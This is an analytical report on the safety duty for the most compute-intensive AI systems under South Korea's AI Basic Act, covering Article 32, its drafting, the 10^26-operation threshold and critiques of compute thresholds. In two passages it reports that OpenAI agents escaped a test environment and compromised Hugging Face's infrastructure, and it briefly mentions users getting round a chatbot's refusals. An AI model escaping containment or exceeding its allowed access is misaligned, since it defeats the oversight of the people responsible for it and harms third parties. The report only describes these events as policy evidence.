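# Safety requirements for high-performance AI in South Korea's AI Basic Act

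## The AI Basic Act, its regulated classes and training compute

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in full the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, is the country's general law on artificial intelligence. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of the Act promotes the AI industry, but a few articles impose duties on companies. One of these, Article 32, sets safety requirements for the AI systems trained with the most computation. Their operators must find and reduce the systems' risks, watch for safety incidents and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which administers the Act.

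South Korea was the first country to put national AI strategy, industrial policy and regulation into a single statute, according to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report from ITIF, a Washington think tank. Article headings published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) show that 17 of the Act's 46 articles are in a chapter on technology and industry, covering subjects such as training data, start-ups, data centres and help with the cost of using AI products. Articles 31 to 36 contain nearly all of the Act's requirements for companies. Lawmakers amended the Act twice before it took effect, adding three articles, all in the industry chapter. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a commentary for the Stimson Center, reports that lawmakers put the promotional share at 80 to 90 per cent. The number of articles is a crude measure, however, because a single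 duty can cost a company more than a chapter of support brings in. ITIF complains that the regulatory parts could undermine the rest.

Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains that the Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so it can cover an American developer with no office in Seoul. The Act exempts AI used only for national defence or security. It does not ban any use of AI outright, and it requires little of most companies that work with AI. The heavier duties apply to products in the regulated classes.

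### Three regulated classes

The Act regulates generative AI, high-impact AI and what the ministry calls high-performance AI. Generative AI, such as an image generator, produces text, sound, images or video by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data. Its operator must tell users in advance that the product runs on AI and must mark the output as AI-generated. If a picture or voice could be mistaken for real, the marking must be clear to the user.

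Article 2 defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and are used in a listed field, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The list includes energy supply, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, police use of biometric data, hiring, lending, transport, public services and the assessment of pupils, and a presidential decree can add to it. This description follows the translation published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

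Operating in a listed field does not by itself make a system high-impact AI. *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025), by the Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, describes a two-step test. The first step is whether the system is used in a listed field. The second is how likely and how severe the harm is, and how far the system raises the risk above what people already face. Operators of high-impact AI must run a risk management plan, explain results as far as the technology allows, protect users, have a human supervise the system and keep the records for five years.

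Some press coverage describes high-impact AI more narrowly than the Act does. The Korea Herald article *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) describes it as fully automated systems, but the Act's definition does not require full automation. The article's description may reflect how officials expected to apply the law. The government told reporters that no domestic service yet fell into the class, but that self-driving vehicles at level 4 or above, which need no human driver within set conditions, might later.

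Whether a system counts as high-performance AI depends mainly on how its developer built it. The Enforcement Decree, the presidential decree that fills in the Act's details, sets a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training and adds one condition about the technology and another about risk, so the class is not purely technical. Jie uses "frontier" AI as a synonym, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The typical candidate is a leading large language model, which trains for months before anyone knows how customers will use it. A hiring tool trained on a laptop can be high-impact AI, but it would fall far below the compute threshold for Article 32.

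High-impact AI is defined by its use and high-performance AI mostly by how it is built, so a system can belong to both classes, as Lee points out. It can also be generative AI. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a Korean-language note on the Act's entry into force, gives the example of a company that develops its own generative AI and uses it to offer loan screening. That company has the duties for both generative AI and high-impact AI. If its model also met the decree's conditions on training, technology and risk, Article 32 would apply too.

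MSIT and commentators use the term "high-performance AI", but the Act does not define it. Future of Privacy Forum's account of the definitions in Article 2 lists generative and high-impact AI but not high-performance AI, and Article 32 identifies the systems it covers by the amount of computation used to train them. Lee attributes the term to the Enforcement Decree. That is doubtful, because Shin & Kim's summary of Article 24 of the final decree lists the conditions and calls AI that meets them "so-called" large-scale AI, which suggests that the name comes from outside the text. MSIT used "high-performance AI" in the title of its draft safety guidelines. American exporters may see the same class called "large-scale advanced AI", the wording in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

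### Who counts as an AI business operator

The duties fall on AI business operators, meaning any company, organisation, individual or government body that does business related to the AI industry. The Act divides them into developers, which develop AI and provide it to others, and AI-using operators, which offer products or services built on AI that a developer has provided. If one company trains a language model and sells access to it, and a start-up in Seoul uses that access to run a tax-advice service, the first company is the developer and the start-up is the AI-using operator. A person who asks the service a tax question is a user, and users have no duties under the Act. A company can be both kinds of operator, as the developer would be if it opened its own tax service.

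Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) warns that the Korean terms do not match "provider" and "deployer" in the European Union's AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum reads the Korean classes as the familiar split between developers and deployers, but Cooley's reading is safer for a company that has to comply with both laws. A European deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own professional work, whereas a Korean AI-using operator has to offer something to others. A firm that only buys a finished chatbot for its staff would therefore be a deployer in Europe and, under the Korean Act's definition, a user in Korea.

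In comments on the draft decree, the technology trade association CCIA (2025) objected that the Act and the draft applied the term "AI business operator" too widely and inconsistently. It asked for separate duties for those who build systems and those who integrate them into services.

Under the final decree, an AI-using operator that buys a high-impact AI system whose developer has already taken the required measures counts as having taken them itself, provided it makes no major change to how the system functions. But under the Ministry of Science and ICT's guideline for operators of high-impact AI, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, a company that creates a high-impact product by building a general-purpose model into its own system counts as a developer. If the Seoul start-up moved from tax advice to loan screening, it could become a developer of high-impact AI without having trained any model. These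 rules allocate the high-impact duties in Article 34 but do not determine who is responsible for a model under Article 32.

### Training compute and the FLOP

A modern AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer gives the model a piece of data, measures the error in its prediction, adjusts the parameters to reduce that error, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. These steps consist of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, and each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it.

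For language models there is a standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads in its training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations, which is almost exactly 10<sup>26</sup>. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those are counted. The ministry's draft guidelines accepted theoretical estimates, statistical methods and logs from the training hardware for calculating training compute, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

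Lawmakers care about training compute because it has tracked capability fairly well. As developers used more computation to train larger models on more data, the models made fewer errors and gained new abilities. Training compute is also practical for regulators because developers can calculate it before training starts, whereas a model's abilities can be tested only after it has been trained, and experts may disagree about the results. Since training on this scale is very expensive, a high threshold does not affect small companies.

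Training compute remains a rough guide to how capable or dangerous a model is. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable over time. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, passing on much of its skill using little computation. Many models improve when they spend more computation on each answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. A specialised model, in biology for instance, might be dangerous at a far smaller size. Because a system must meet the Korean decree's conditions on technology and risk in addition to the compute threshold, those conditions can exclude a harmless model above the threshold but cannot bring in a dangerous one below it.

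The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations is the cumulative amount of computation used for training, as Shin & Kim and the Korean news site Digital Today both correctly describe it. A common mistake is to read it as a speed. The English translation of a November 2025 press release, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the threshold as operations "per second", but the annex to the same release gives plain operations, so the error may be the translator's. Lee makes the same error and adds a footnote that explains FLOPs as a measure of how fast a computer works. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because FLOPs with a small "s" is usually the plural, while FLOPS with a capital "S" usually means operations per second.

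The two readings lead to very different laws. A leading AI chip in the mid-2020s performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. A developer running 50,000 such chips at 40 per cent of full speed reaches a total of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 58 days. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations per second would take a hundred billion of them running at full speed at once, so no model would qualify. Speed is also a property of the machine, so using half as many chips for twice as long would halve the speed without changing the model or its training compute.

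### Which texts bind

Baker Botts lists four layers of rules in descending order: the Act, the Enforcement Decree, ministerial notices and guidelines. The Act applies a safety duty above a certain level of training compute, and the decree sets that level, so the government can change it without a new vote in the National Assembly. Ministerial notices specify how to carry out the duty, such as what to assess and when to submit the results. Guidelines offer methods, examples and forms, including ways to count training operations.

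The Act and the decree are binding. A notice is generally binding too once the minister adopts it, because the Act leaves that level of detail to the minister. High-impact AI is an exception, since under Article 34(2) the minister may publish detailed measures for that class but may only recommend that operators follow them. Drafts are not binding, and MSIT published many of them. In September 2025 alone it released two draft notices and five draft guidelines, by Bae, Kim & Lee's count, along with the draft decree.

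Even the final guidelines are not binding. The ministry's guideline for operators of high-impact AI explicitly disclaims legal force. The safety guidelines for Article 32, which MSIT released on the day the Act took effect, describe themselves as a reference to support compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines* (2026). The decree is legally binding, although Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* calls the decree and the guidelines together "interpretive rather than legally binding". A company that fulfils Article 32 by a method the guidelines don't mention has broken no rule, but it would still have to satisfy the ministry, which wrote the guidelines to show what it expects.

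## How the safety duty entered the statute, 2024 to January 2025

The wording of Article 32 closely follows a bill by Jeong Jeom-sig, a lawmaker from the People Power Party, which then held the presidency. Jeong introduced it within weeks of the opening of the 22nd National Assembly at the end of May 2024. Chambers' *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI* describes as unusual the bill's extra duties for companies whose generative AI had used more training compute than a threshold the decree would set. Those companies would have to identify, assess and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle, and set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. Article 32 contains the same two duties but extends them from generative AI to any AI system above the threshold.

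### Nineteen bills

The first AI bill dates from July 2020, and lawmakers filed eleven in the previous Assembly. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, recounts that a subcommittee approved a merged text in February 2023 that included a principle of allowing AI products first and regulating them later. Civic groups objected, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the principle, and the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

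Ten new bills were pending by 24 September 2024, when the science committee held its first public hearing on them. According to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024), the People Power Party put industrial promotion first, while the opposition Democratic Party put more weight on safety. Bae Kyung-hoon, then head of LG's AI research institute and later science minister, recommended minimal standards that lawmakers could refine over time. A speaker from the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy wanted effective enforcement. Jeong's compute-based duty was partly an exception to the party division, since it came from the party that stressed promotion.

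By the end of October there were at least eleven bills, since a joint opinion by four civic groups covered that many. The groups' first opinion, on 1 July, had focused on Jeong's bill. That bill's title differs from the final Act's by little more than the word "framework", which suggests that the committee used the bill as a main basis for the merged text. Shin & Kim list nineteen bills in the final count: five from the People Power Party, twelve from the opposition and two joint bills.

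The parties agreed quickly once their leaders wanted a law. Their policy chiefs settled on an AI law on 13 November, and the subcommittee approved a merged bill on 21 November, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*. The merged bill left out a category of prohibited AI, which civic groups wanted and industry feared. It also replaced the term "high-risk AI" with "high-impact AI". Lee Hae-min, a lawmaker from a small opposition party who had worked at Google, proposed the new term. In The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI'*, Lee defended the absence of bans by saying "you cannot regulate imagination", and placed the law between the European and American approaches.

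The reasons for these changes are on record, but the reason for Article 32 is harder to find. Park's account of the legislative process does not explain why the committee adopted Jeong's duty or extended it beyond generative AI. A specialist reporter also missed the duty. On 26 November, Yoo (2024) reported the full committee's unanimous vote in *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval*, written for the news service MLex, and expected the law to exclude high-performance foundation models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, the models that a compute threshold is most likely to cover.

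Weak scrutiny may be part of the explanation. The same committee oversees broadcasting, a bitterly partisan subject in South Korea, and Park reports that eleven of its twenty members were former journalists while three had a background in science or technology. Park is not neutral, having advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the European approach and later helped to draft amendments. But Ahn Cheol-soo, who sponsored one of the nineteen bills, also complains in The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party* (2026) that disputes over broadcasting delayed the AI law and crowded out discussion of the industry.

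The Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks bills before the final vote, considered this one on 17 December. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports arguments over the defence exemption, copyright in training data and the ministry's power to investigate companies, but none over the safety duty itself. Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected that the investigation clause, Article 40, had appeared only in the merged bill. The objection failed, and the clause now lets the ministry check compliance with Article 32. The committee's chairman thought the Assembly should pass the law first and amend any unfinished parts later.

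The plenary vote followed on 26 December, during a constitutional crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law on 3 December, and the Assembly had impeached him on 14 December. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* nevertheless describes overwhelming support from both sides, and Andrews's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation* reports that 260 of 264 lawmakers voted in favour. The Assembly sent the bill to the acting president on 10 January 2025, and the government promulgated it on 21 January. When it announced the result, the Ministry of Science and ICT presented high-impact and generative AI as the objects of regulation and mentioned Article 32 only by its heading.

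### The models lawmakers had before them

The same announcement named President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and the European Union's June 2024 AI Act as foreign precedents. Both used training compute to identify the models that needed the most attention.

Section 4.2 of the American order required developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to report to the federal government on their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The order mainly gave the government information and did not oblige companies to reduce any risks they found. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, one day before South Korea promulgated its Act. South Korea later took its threshold from the order, which was by then no longer in force.

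The European threshold is ten times lower. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the EU presumes a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to have "high impact capabilities", a term unrelated to high-impact AI in the Korean Act. The developer must then assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. A model with one trillion parameters would reach the European threshold after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens of text. In substance, Article 32 is closer to the European rule than to the American order because it requires a company to act on risks as well as describe them.

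Park names a third model, California's Senate Bill 1047, as a partial inspiration for Article 32. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the bill covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over 100 million dollars. Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that it would also have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". California's governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024, two months before the Korean committee's vote. Article 32 has no cost test. It also has no shutdown requirement, although Perez points out that an older Korean statute, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, provides for the emergency shutdown of "intelligent information services".

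South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, where governments issued the Seoul Declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the South Korean firms Samsung Electronics and Naver, separately signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models across the lifecycle, to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the intolerable level.

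These promises were voluntary and set no compute threshold. Park links Article 32 to two government statements, the Seoul Declaration and its predecessor, the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, but the companies' commitments are closer to it in content. They cover identifying, assessing and managing risks, and Article 32 covers identifying, assessing and mitigating them. Jeong introduced the bill within six weeks of the summit, so a direct influence is plausible, but the similar wording does not prove one because these terms are common in risk management. Article 32 leaves out the companies' most demanding promise, which was not to release a model if they could not reduce its risks to a tolerable level. It neither defines a tolerable level nor forbids such a release.

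### Article 32, paragraph by paragraph

Article 32 is titled "Obligation to ensure AI safety" and has three paragraphs. The quotations below come from the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation, which Park reproduces with a few abbreviations.

Paragraph 1 places the duty on AI business operators and applies it to any AI system whose "cumulative amount of computation for learning" (that is, training) reaches a standard set by presidential decree. Compute is the only criterion in the paragraph, and the decree adds the conditions on technology and risk.

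The operator must then identify, assess and mitigate risks "throughout the entire AI lifecycle". A single check before launch would not satisfy this, because the lifecycle includes development, training and customer use. The operator must also establish a risk management system that monitors and responds to "AI-related safety accidents". If a chatbot might give usable instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, the first duty would cover testing for that ability and training the model to refuse such requests. The second would cover noticing after release that someone had found a way round the refusals, and fixing the weakness.

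Paragraph 2 requires the operator to give the science minister the results of this work, in the form of an account of how it has carried out the two tasks. The operator does not have to publish the results or file a report each time something goes wrong, and Article 32 does not make the minister's approval a condition of releasing a system.

Under paragraph 3, the minister "shall" determine and announce the specific methods for the two tasks and the details of submission, so issuing this notice is mandatory.

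Three other articles support the duty. Under Article 36, the domestic representative of a large foreign operator submits the results on its behalf. Article 40 lets the ministry investigate a suspected breach of paragraph 1 or 2 of Article 32 and order the operator to stop or correct it. Article 43 caps fines at 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars), but Shin & Kim's list of finable conduct does not include a breach of Article 32. An operator that neglects its risk assessment can be fined only if it then disobeys the ministry's order.

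### What the text left open

The Act sets no figure for the training-compute threshold. Lawmakers could have adopted either of two foreign figures, one ten times the other, but they left the choice to the government, which chose the higher one a year later. Delegating the choice made some sense because a figure in the statute could have become outdated before the Assembly could amend it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that training compute for frontier systems doubles about every six months, which works out to a tenfold increase in about 20 months. But delegation also meant that the Assembly voted for a safety duty without knowing whether it would apply to dozens of systems or to none.

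The word "cumulative" also needs interpretation when a company builds on another company's finished model. Article 32 does not specify whether the second company's count starts from zero or includes the operations that the first company used. The second company may train the model further on medical records, for example, or add parameters and continue training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* treats both techniques as possible ways around the American and European thresholds, because they raise a model's capability with much less computation than training a new one.

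It is also unclear whether the duty applies to a model or a system. Article 32 refers to an AI system, which the Act defines, in CSET's translation, as one that "infers results such as predictions, recommendations, and decisions" with some autonomy and adaptability. The Act does not define an AI model, but training compute is a property of the model. A developer might use one language model in a chatbot, a programming assistant and a service for other companies. Article 32 does not specify whether that developer has one system to assess or three, or whether a new version of the chatbot needs a new submission. The ministry and its critics were still arguing about the distinction in 2026.

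The text also doesn't specify who in the supply chain bears the duty. It falls on "an AI business operator", a term that covers both the company that trains a model and the company that builds a service on it. Park contrasts this with the EU's law, which assigns the equivalent duties to the provider of the model. Read literally, Article 32 could bind a start-up in Seoul that offers tax advice through an American developer's model. The start-up would have to mitigate risks "throughout the entire AI lifecycle", even though it did not train the model and cannot inspect it. According to Park, the ministry's later rules avoid this by placing the safety duty on developers.

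Finally, Article 32 does not define a safety accident or set a minimum level of harm. Park's text has "accidents" where Chambers' summary of Jeong's bill has "incidents". In English, an accident usually implies that harm has occurred, whereas an incident can be a near miss. An operator with only the statute to go by could not be sure whether its monitoring system had to cover an event like the one Perez describes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment onto the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was to another company's computers, and it happened during an internal test rather than in a service that customers were using.

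## How the compute threshold was set, September 2025 to January 2026

The National Assembly left the training-compute figure in Article 32 to the government. MSIT proposed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in its first draft of the Enforcement Decree, on 8 September 2025, and kept that figure through two rounds of consultation. Under the final decree, the safety duties apply only to a system that meets the compute threshold and two other conditions, one about its technology and one about its risks.

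### From first draft to final decree

The ministry presented its first draft of the decree to the National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body that coordinates AI policy across the ministries. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported that the ministry promised "minimum necessary regulation" and planned to finish the decree within the year. The draft had 32 main articles, according to Bae, Kim & Lee, and the ministry had drawn on more than 70 consultations with industry and civic groups. On 17 September, the ministry added a draft notice and draft guidelines on the safety duty.

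A revised draft followed on 12 November, with the compute threshold in Article 23. The Ministry of Science and ICT invited comments on this draft until 22 December, and on the notices and guidelines until 21 January 2026. It published the final safety guidelines on 22 January, so comments sent just before the deadline are unlikely to have had much effect on them.

The president signed the final decree, Presidential Decree No. 36053, on 21 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. The threshold was now in Article 24. The decree and the duty took effect the next day, though anyone who had followed the drafts had known the figure for more than four months.

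The ministry did change another rule that matters for Article 32. Large foreign operators must appoint a domestic representative, who submits their safety results. The size tests, based on revenue and number of Korean users, stayed much the same, but the drafts also covered smaller foreign companies after an incident. According to ITIF, the September draft covered any company ordered to take corrective action after a serious safety incident. The November draft covered companies that had received a request for data about an incident. Under the final decree, a smaller company needs a representative only if the ministry has fined it for disobeying an order. A small foreign developer could therefore have a serious incident, correct the problem when ordered to, and never need a representative in Korea.

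### The ministry's reasons for 10<sup>26</sup>

In its November press release, the ministry gave regulation abroad and advances in AI technology as its reasons for the figure. The release cites the American standard of 10<sup>26</sup>. Its annex adds California's Frontier AI Transparency Act, which uses the same number, and the EU's AI Act, which uses 10<sup>25</sup>.

The threshold had less support in American law when the ministry first proposed it in September 2025. President Trump had revoked the federal order that January, and California's governor did not sign that state's act until 29 September, three weeks after the Korean draft. The European duties for general-purpose models had applied since August. Practice abroad was at least as good an argument for 10<sup>25</sup>, and the ministry did not explain in its release why it preferred the higher figure.

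The release does not explain the argument from technical progress either, but it is presumably that developers use more computation every year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Starting with a high threshold delays the point at which it covers models that are no longer unusual. Technical progress can also be an argument for a low threshold, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation.

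A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost roughly 140 million dollars. This assumes a price of two dollars per chip-hour and about 69 million chip-hours, based on the chip speed and 40 per cent utilisation used earlier. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would cost about 14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. The ministry wrote that it had drafted the decree to promote the industry rather than regulate it, with the growth of Korean AI companies in mind. It probably chose 10<sup>26</sup> partly to spare those companies, although the release doesn't list this as a reason.

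Stopping training at 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations produces practically the same model as stopping just over the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. All numerical limits, including speed limits, have this defect, so it is more useful to ask whether the threshold separates the right groups of models well enough.

### The three-part test

Under Article 24 of the final decree, the safety duties apply to an AI system if:

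1. its training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations in total;
2. it uses the most advanced AI technology; and
3. it raises a concern of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

All three conditions must hold. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) joins them with "and", and ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026), a news article on the spread of frontier AI regulation, says explicitly that a system must meet all of them. The International Trade Administration gives American exporters the same three criteria. A model that took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train but can only compose music would probably fail the third condition. A small model fails the first even if it can design dangerous viruses.

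Many summaries mention only the compute threshold. Lee defines high-performance AI by the number of operations alone, and Jie describes the test as a set of technical thresholds. Omitting the other conditions does little harm to general readers, since most systems fall below the compute threshold anyway. But it could mislead developers whose models exceed the threshold, since they may still be able to argue from the other conditions that Article 32 does not apply.

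ITIF's report, published while the September draft was current, also describes the decree's test as based on compute alone, which may have been accurate at the time. Bae, Kim & Lee found the three conditions in the draft notice on safety duties. Baker Botts likewise says the notice defined which systems the duty would cover. By November, the ministry's summary placed the extra conditions in the decree.

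The conditions on advanced technology and risk belong in the decree more than in the notice, because a notice is meant to settle how operators comply, not who has the duty. They don't fit perfectly in the decree either, because Article 32 requires the government to set a standard for cumulative computation and mentions neither condition. A court could reasonably ask whether a decree may narrow a statutory duty in this way, but the companies that Article 32 might cover benefit from the narrowing, so they have no reason to challenge it.

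In its note on the 2025 drafts, Baker Botts described the duty as covering systems above 10<sup>26</sup> operations "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". On that reading, the ministry could have designated the small virus-design model because of its dangers.

This was probably a misreading. The same note says elsewhere that the draft used both a compute threshold and additional risk criteria. Bae, Kim & Lee's account of the same draft notice lists the conditions together, and the annex to the November release explains that the decree adds technology and risk factors even for systems that have reached the threshold. The Act also rules out a second route, because Article 32 applies only to systems above the compute standard, and neither a decree nor a notice can extend it to systems below it. To cover small but dangerous models, the government would have to lower the threshold for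 everyone or ask the Assembly to amend the Act.

### Estimating training compute

The formula introduced earlier, 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens, lets an outsider estimate whether a language model meets the first condition.

Training a model with one trillion parameters, all of them used for every token, on 20 trillion tokens of text would take an estimated 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, operations, which is 20 per cent above the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters and the same training text would need a tenth as many, 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That is above the European threshold but far below the Korean one, and the developer would have to train the model on about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup>.

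The phrase "used per token" matters because many large models are "mixtures of experts". Part of such a model is divided into separate groups of parameters, and the model uses only a few of these groups for each token. A model with one trillion parameters might use 100 billion of them for each token. Training it would then take the same compute as training a 100-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens.

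| Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Meets the compute condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes |
| 100 billion | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |
| 1 trillion | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |

A company's announcement of a "trillion-parameter model" is therefore not enough to tell whether the model meets the compute condition. If it does, whether Article 32 applies depends on the other two conditions, which cannot be assessed with a formula.

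The formula is an approximation that leaves out some of the arithmetic, mainly the comparisons a language model makes between the tokens in a passage, which take up a larger share of the computation when passages are long. An error of ten or twenty per cent would not move the second or third model in the table across the threshold. The first is close enough to the threshold that its developer would want to check the estimate against training records.

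### What the guidelines count

According to Bae, Kim & Lee, the draft safety guidelines of September 2025 addressed which systems the threshold covers, when a developer should measure cumulative compute, which components to include and how to calculate the total. The final guidelines of January 2026 also cover how to decide whether the duty applies and who bears it, according to Digital Policy Alert. Neither source lists the components that the ministry wants companies to include.

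The draft lists three counting methods. The theoretical method uses the formula above, or a more exact version of it for a particular model. With an empirical method, a developer might measure the operations in a sample of training steps and multiply by the number of steps. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they actually reached, and the length of the run. Training the first model in the table would take 50,000 of the chips described earlier about 69 days.

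These methods can give different totals for the same model. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. If they repeat the whole prediction step, training takes about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. A model with a theoretical total of 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would then show 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> in the hardware logs. The repeated operations don't improve the model, so excluding them makes more sense if the aim is to measure capability. But the Act refers to computation used for training, which includes them.

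The choice of which computation to count can matter even more. Developers usually train a language model first on a huge body of text, then on selected examples, and then by having it attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. The word "cumulative" in Article 32 is a good reason to count all these stages. It is less clear whether to count the computation the model uses to produce its attempts, since it is generating text at that point and not yet learning from it. The same doubt applies when a different model writes the training text. Abandoned experiments probably fall outside the count, because they trained other models. Further training by a second company is harder to classify, and the ministry returned to it in a draft rule in 2026.

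The duty covers the whole lifecycle, including development, so a developer that counted compute only after training had finished could discover that it should have been assessing risks for months. It can avoid this by calculating the planned total before training and updating the figure if the plan changes.

### The case against compute thresholds

ITIF recommended in 2025 that the Assembly remove compute from Article 32. It argued that compute measures the resources that went into a model, not the effects of using it. It added, citing Stanford University researchers, that compute does not reliably predict a model's abilities or risks. Different kinds of AI also need very different amounts of compute, so a threshold suited to language models may miss powerful systems that work with images, while a lower one would cover many harmless systems.

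ITIF also objects that a little further training can greatly increase a model's impact, and that technical progress makes any fixed number out of date. For example, if better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in January 2026 would take 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> three years later, about as much as the 100-billion-parameter model in the table. The decree would cover the first model with that ability but miss later, equally capable models that used less computation.

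Distillation, training a small model on a large one's answers, opens a wider gap. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of these answers takes about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. The small model will not match the large one at everything, but it might come close in one dangerous subject if the developer chose the answers with that subject in mind.

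Computation after training further weakens the link between training compute and danger, and the threshold does not count it. The effect is greatest when a model works for hours on a single task, or when many copies of it run at once and another program picks the best result.

ITIF proposes replacing the threshold with testing of deployed AI systems by South Korea's AI Safety Institute. The institute would examine systems in high-impact fields such as health care and finance, collect reports of failures, and publish its findings. This testing would produce better evidence about actual harm than any count of operations can. ITIF points out that a model that seems safe in a laboratory may behave differently in a hospital.

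As a replacement for Article 32, though, the proposal has a serious weakness, because evaluation would begin only after people were already using the system. A developer that has published a model's parameters for download cannot recall them when the institute finds a problem. Testing after deployment also would not have covered the OpenAI agents that escaped from an internal test in July 2026. The institute would still need a way to decide which of the thousands of deployed models to examine first, and training compute is an obvious candidate.

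### Compute as a first filter

The case for a compute threshold is much stronger if it only selects models for a closer look. The threshold then assumes only that the most capable general-purpose models have usually needed the most computation, and that regulators can't list in advance every dangerous ability such a model might have. It doesn't assume that compute measures danger. A count of operations is available before training, costs almost nothing, and can be checked against hardware logs by a ministry, a combination that no test of a model's behaviour offers.

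A first filter should select too many models rather than too few, because the risk assessment that follows can identify the harmless ones. If a harmless model is selected, a company that has just spent about $140 million on training has to carry out an unnecessary assessment. Missing a dangerous model is far worse, because its developer then has no duty under Article 32 to look for the danger.

By that standard, the Korean test is the wrong way round. It starts with the higher of the two figures used abroad, and its two extra conditions can only remove systems from the class. Under the EU's rules, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not belong in the class, but the European Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold.

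The extra conditions answer part of the criticism. ZDNet Korea describes the approach as weighing training compute, the level of technology and the expected extent of harm together, instead of considering only a system's purpose. The risk condition addresses ITIF's complaint that compute does not measure a model's effects, at least for harmless models above the threshold. The technology condition helps as the threshold ages. If training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations become routine, an ordinary model of that size will no longer use the most advanced technology, so the requirements will stop applying to it without any amendment to the decree.

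But critics concerned about safety mostly worry about models below the threshold, which the conditions do not affect. The conditions mainly protect companies from a duty that already applied to few systems.

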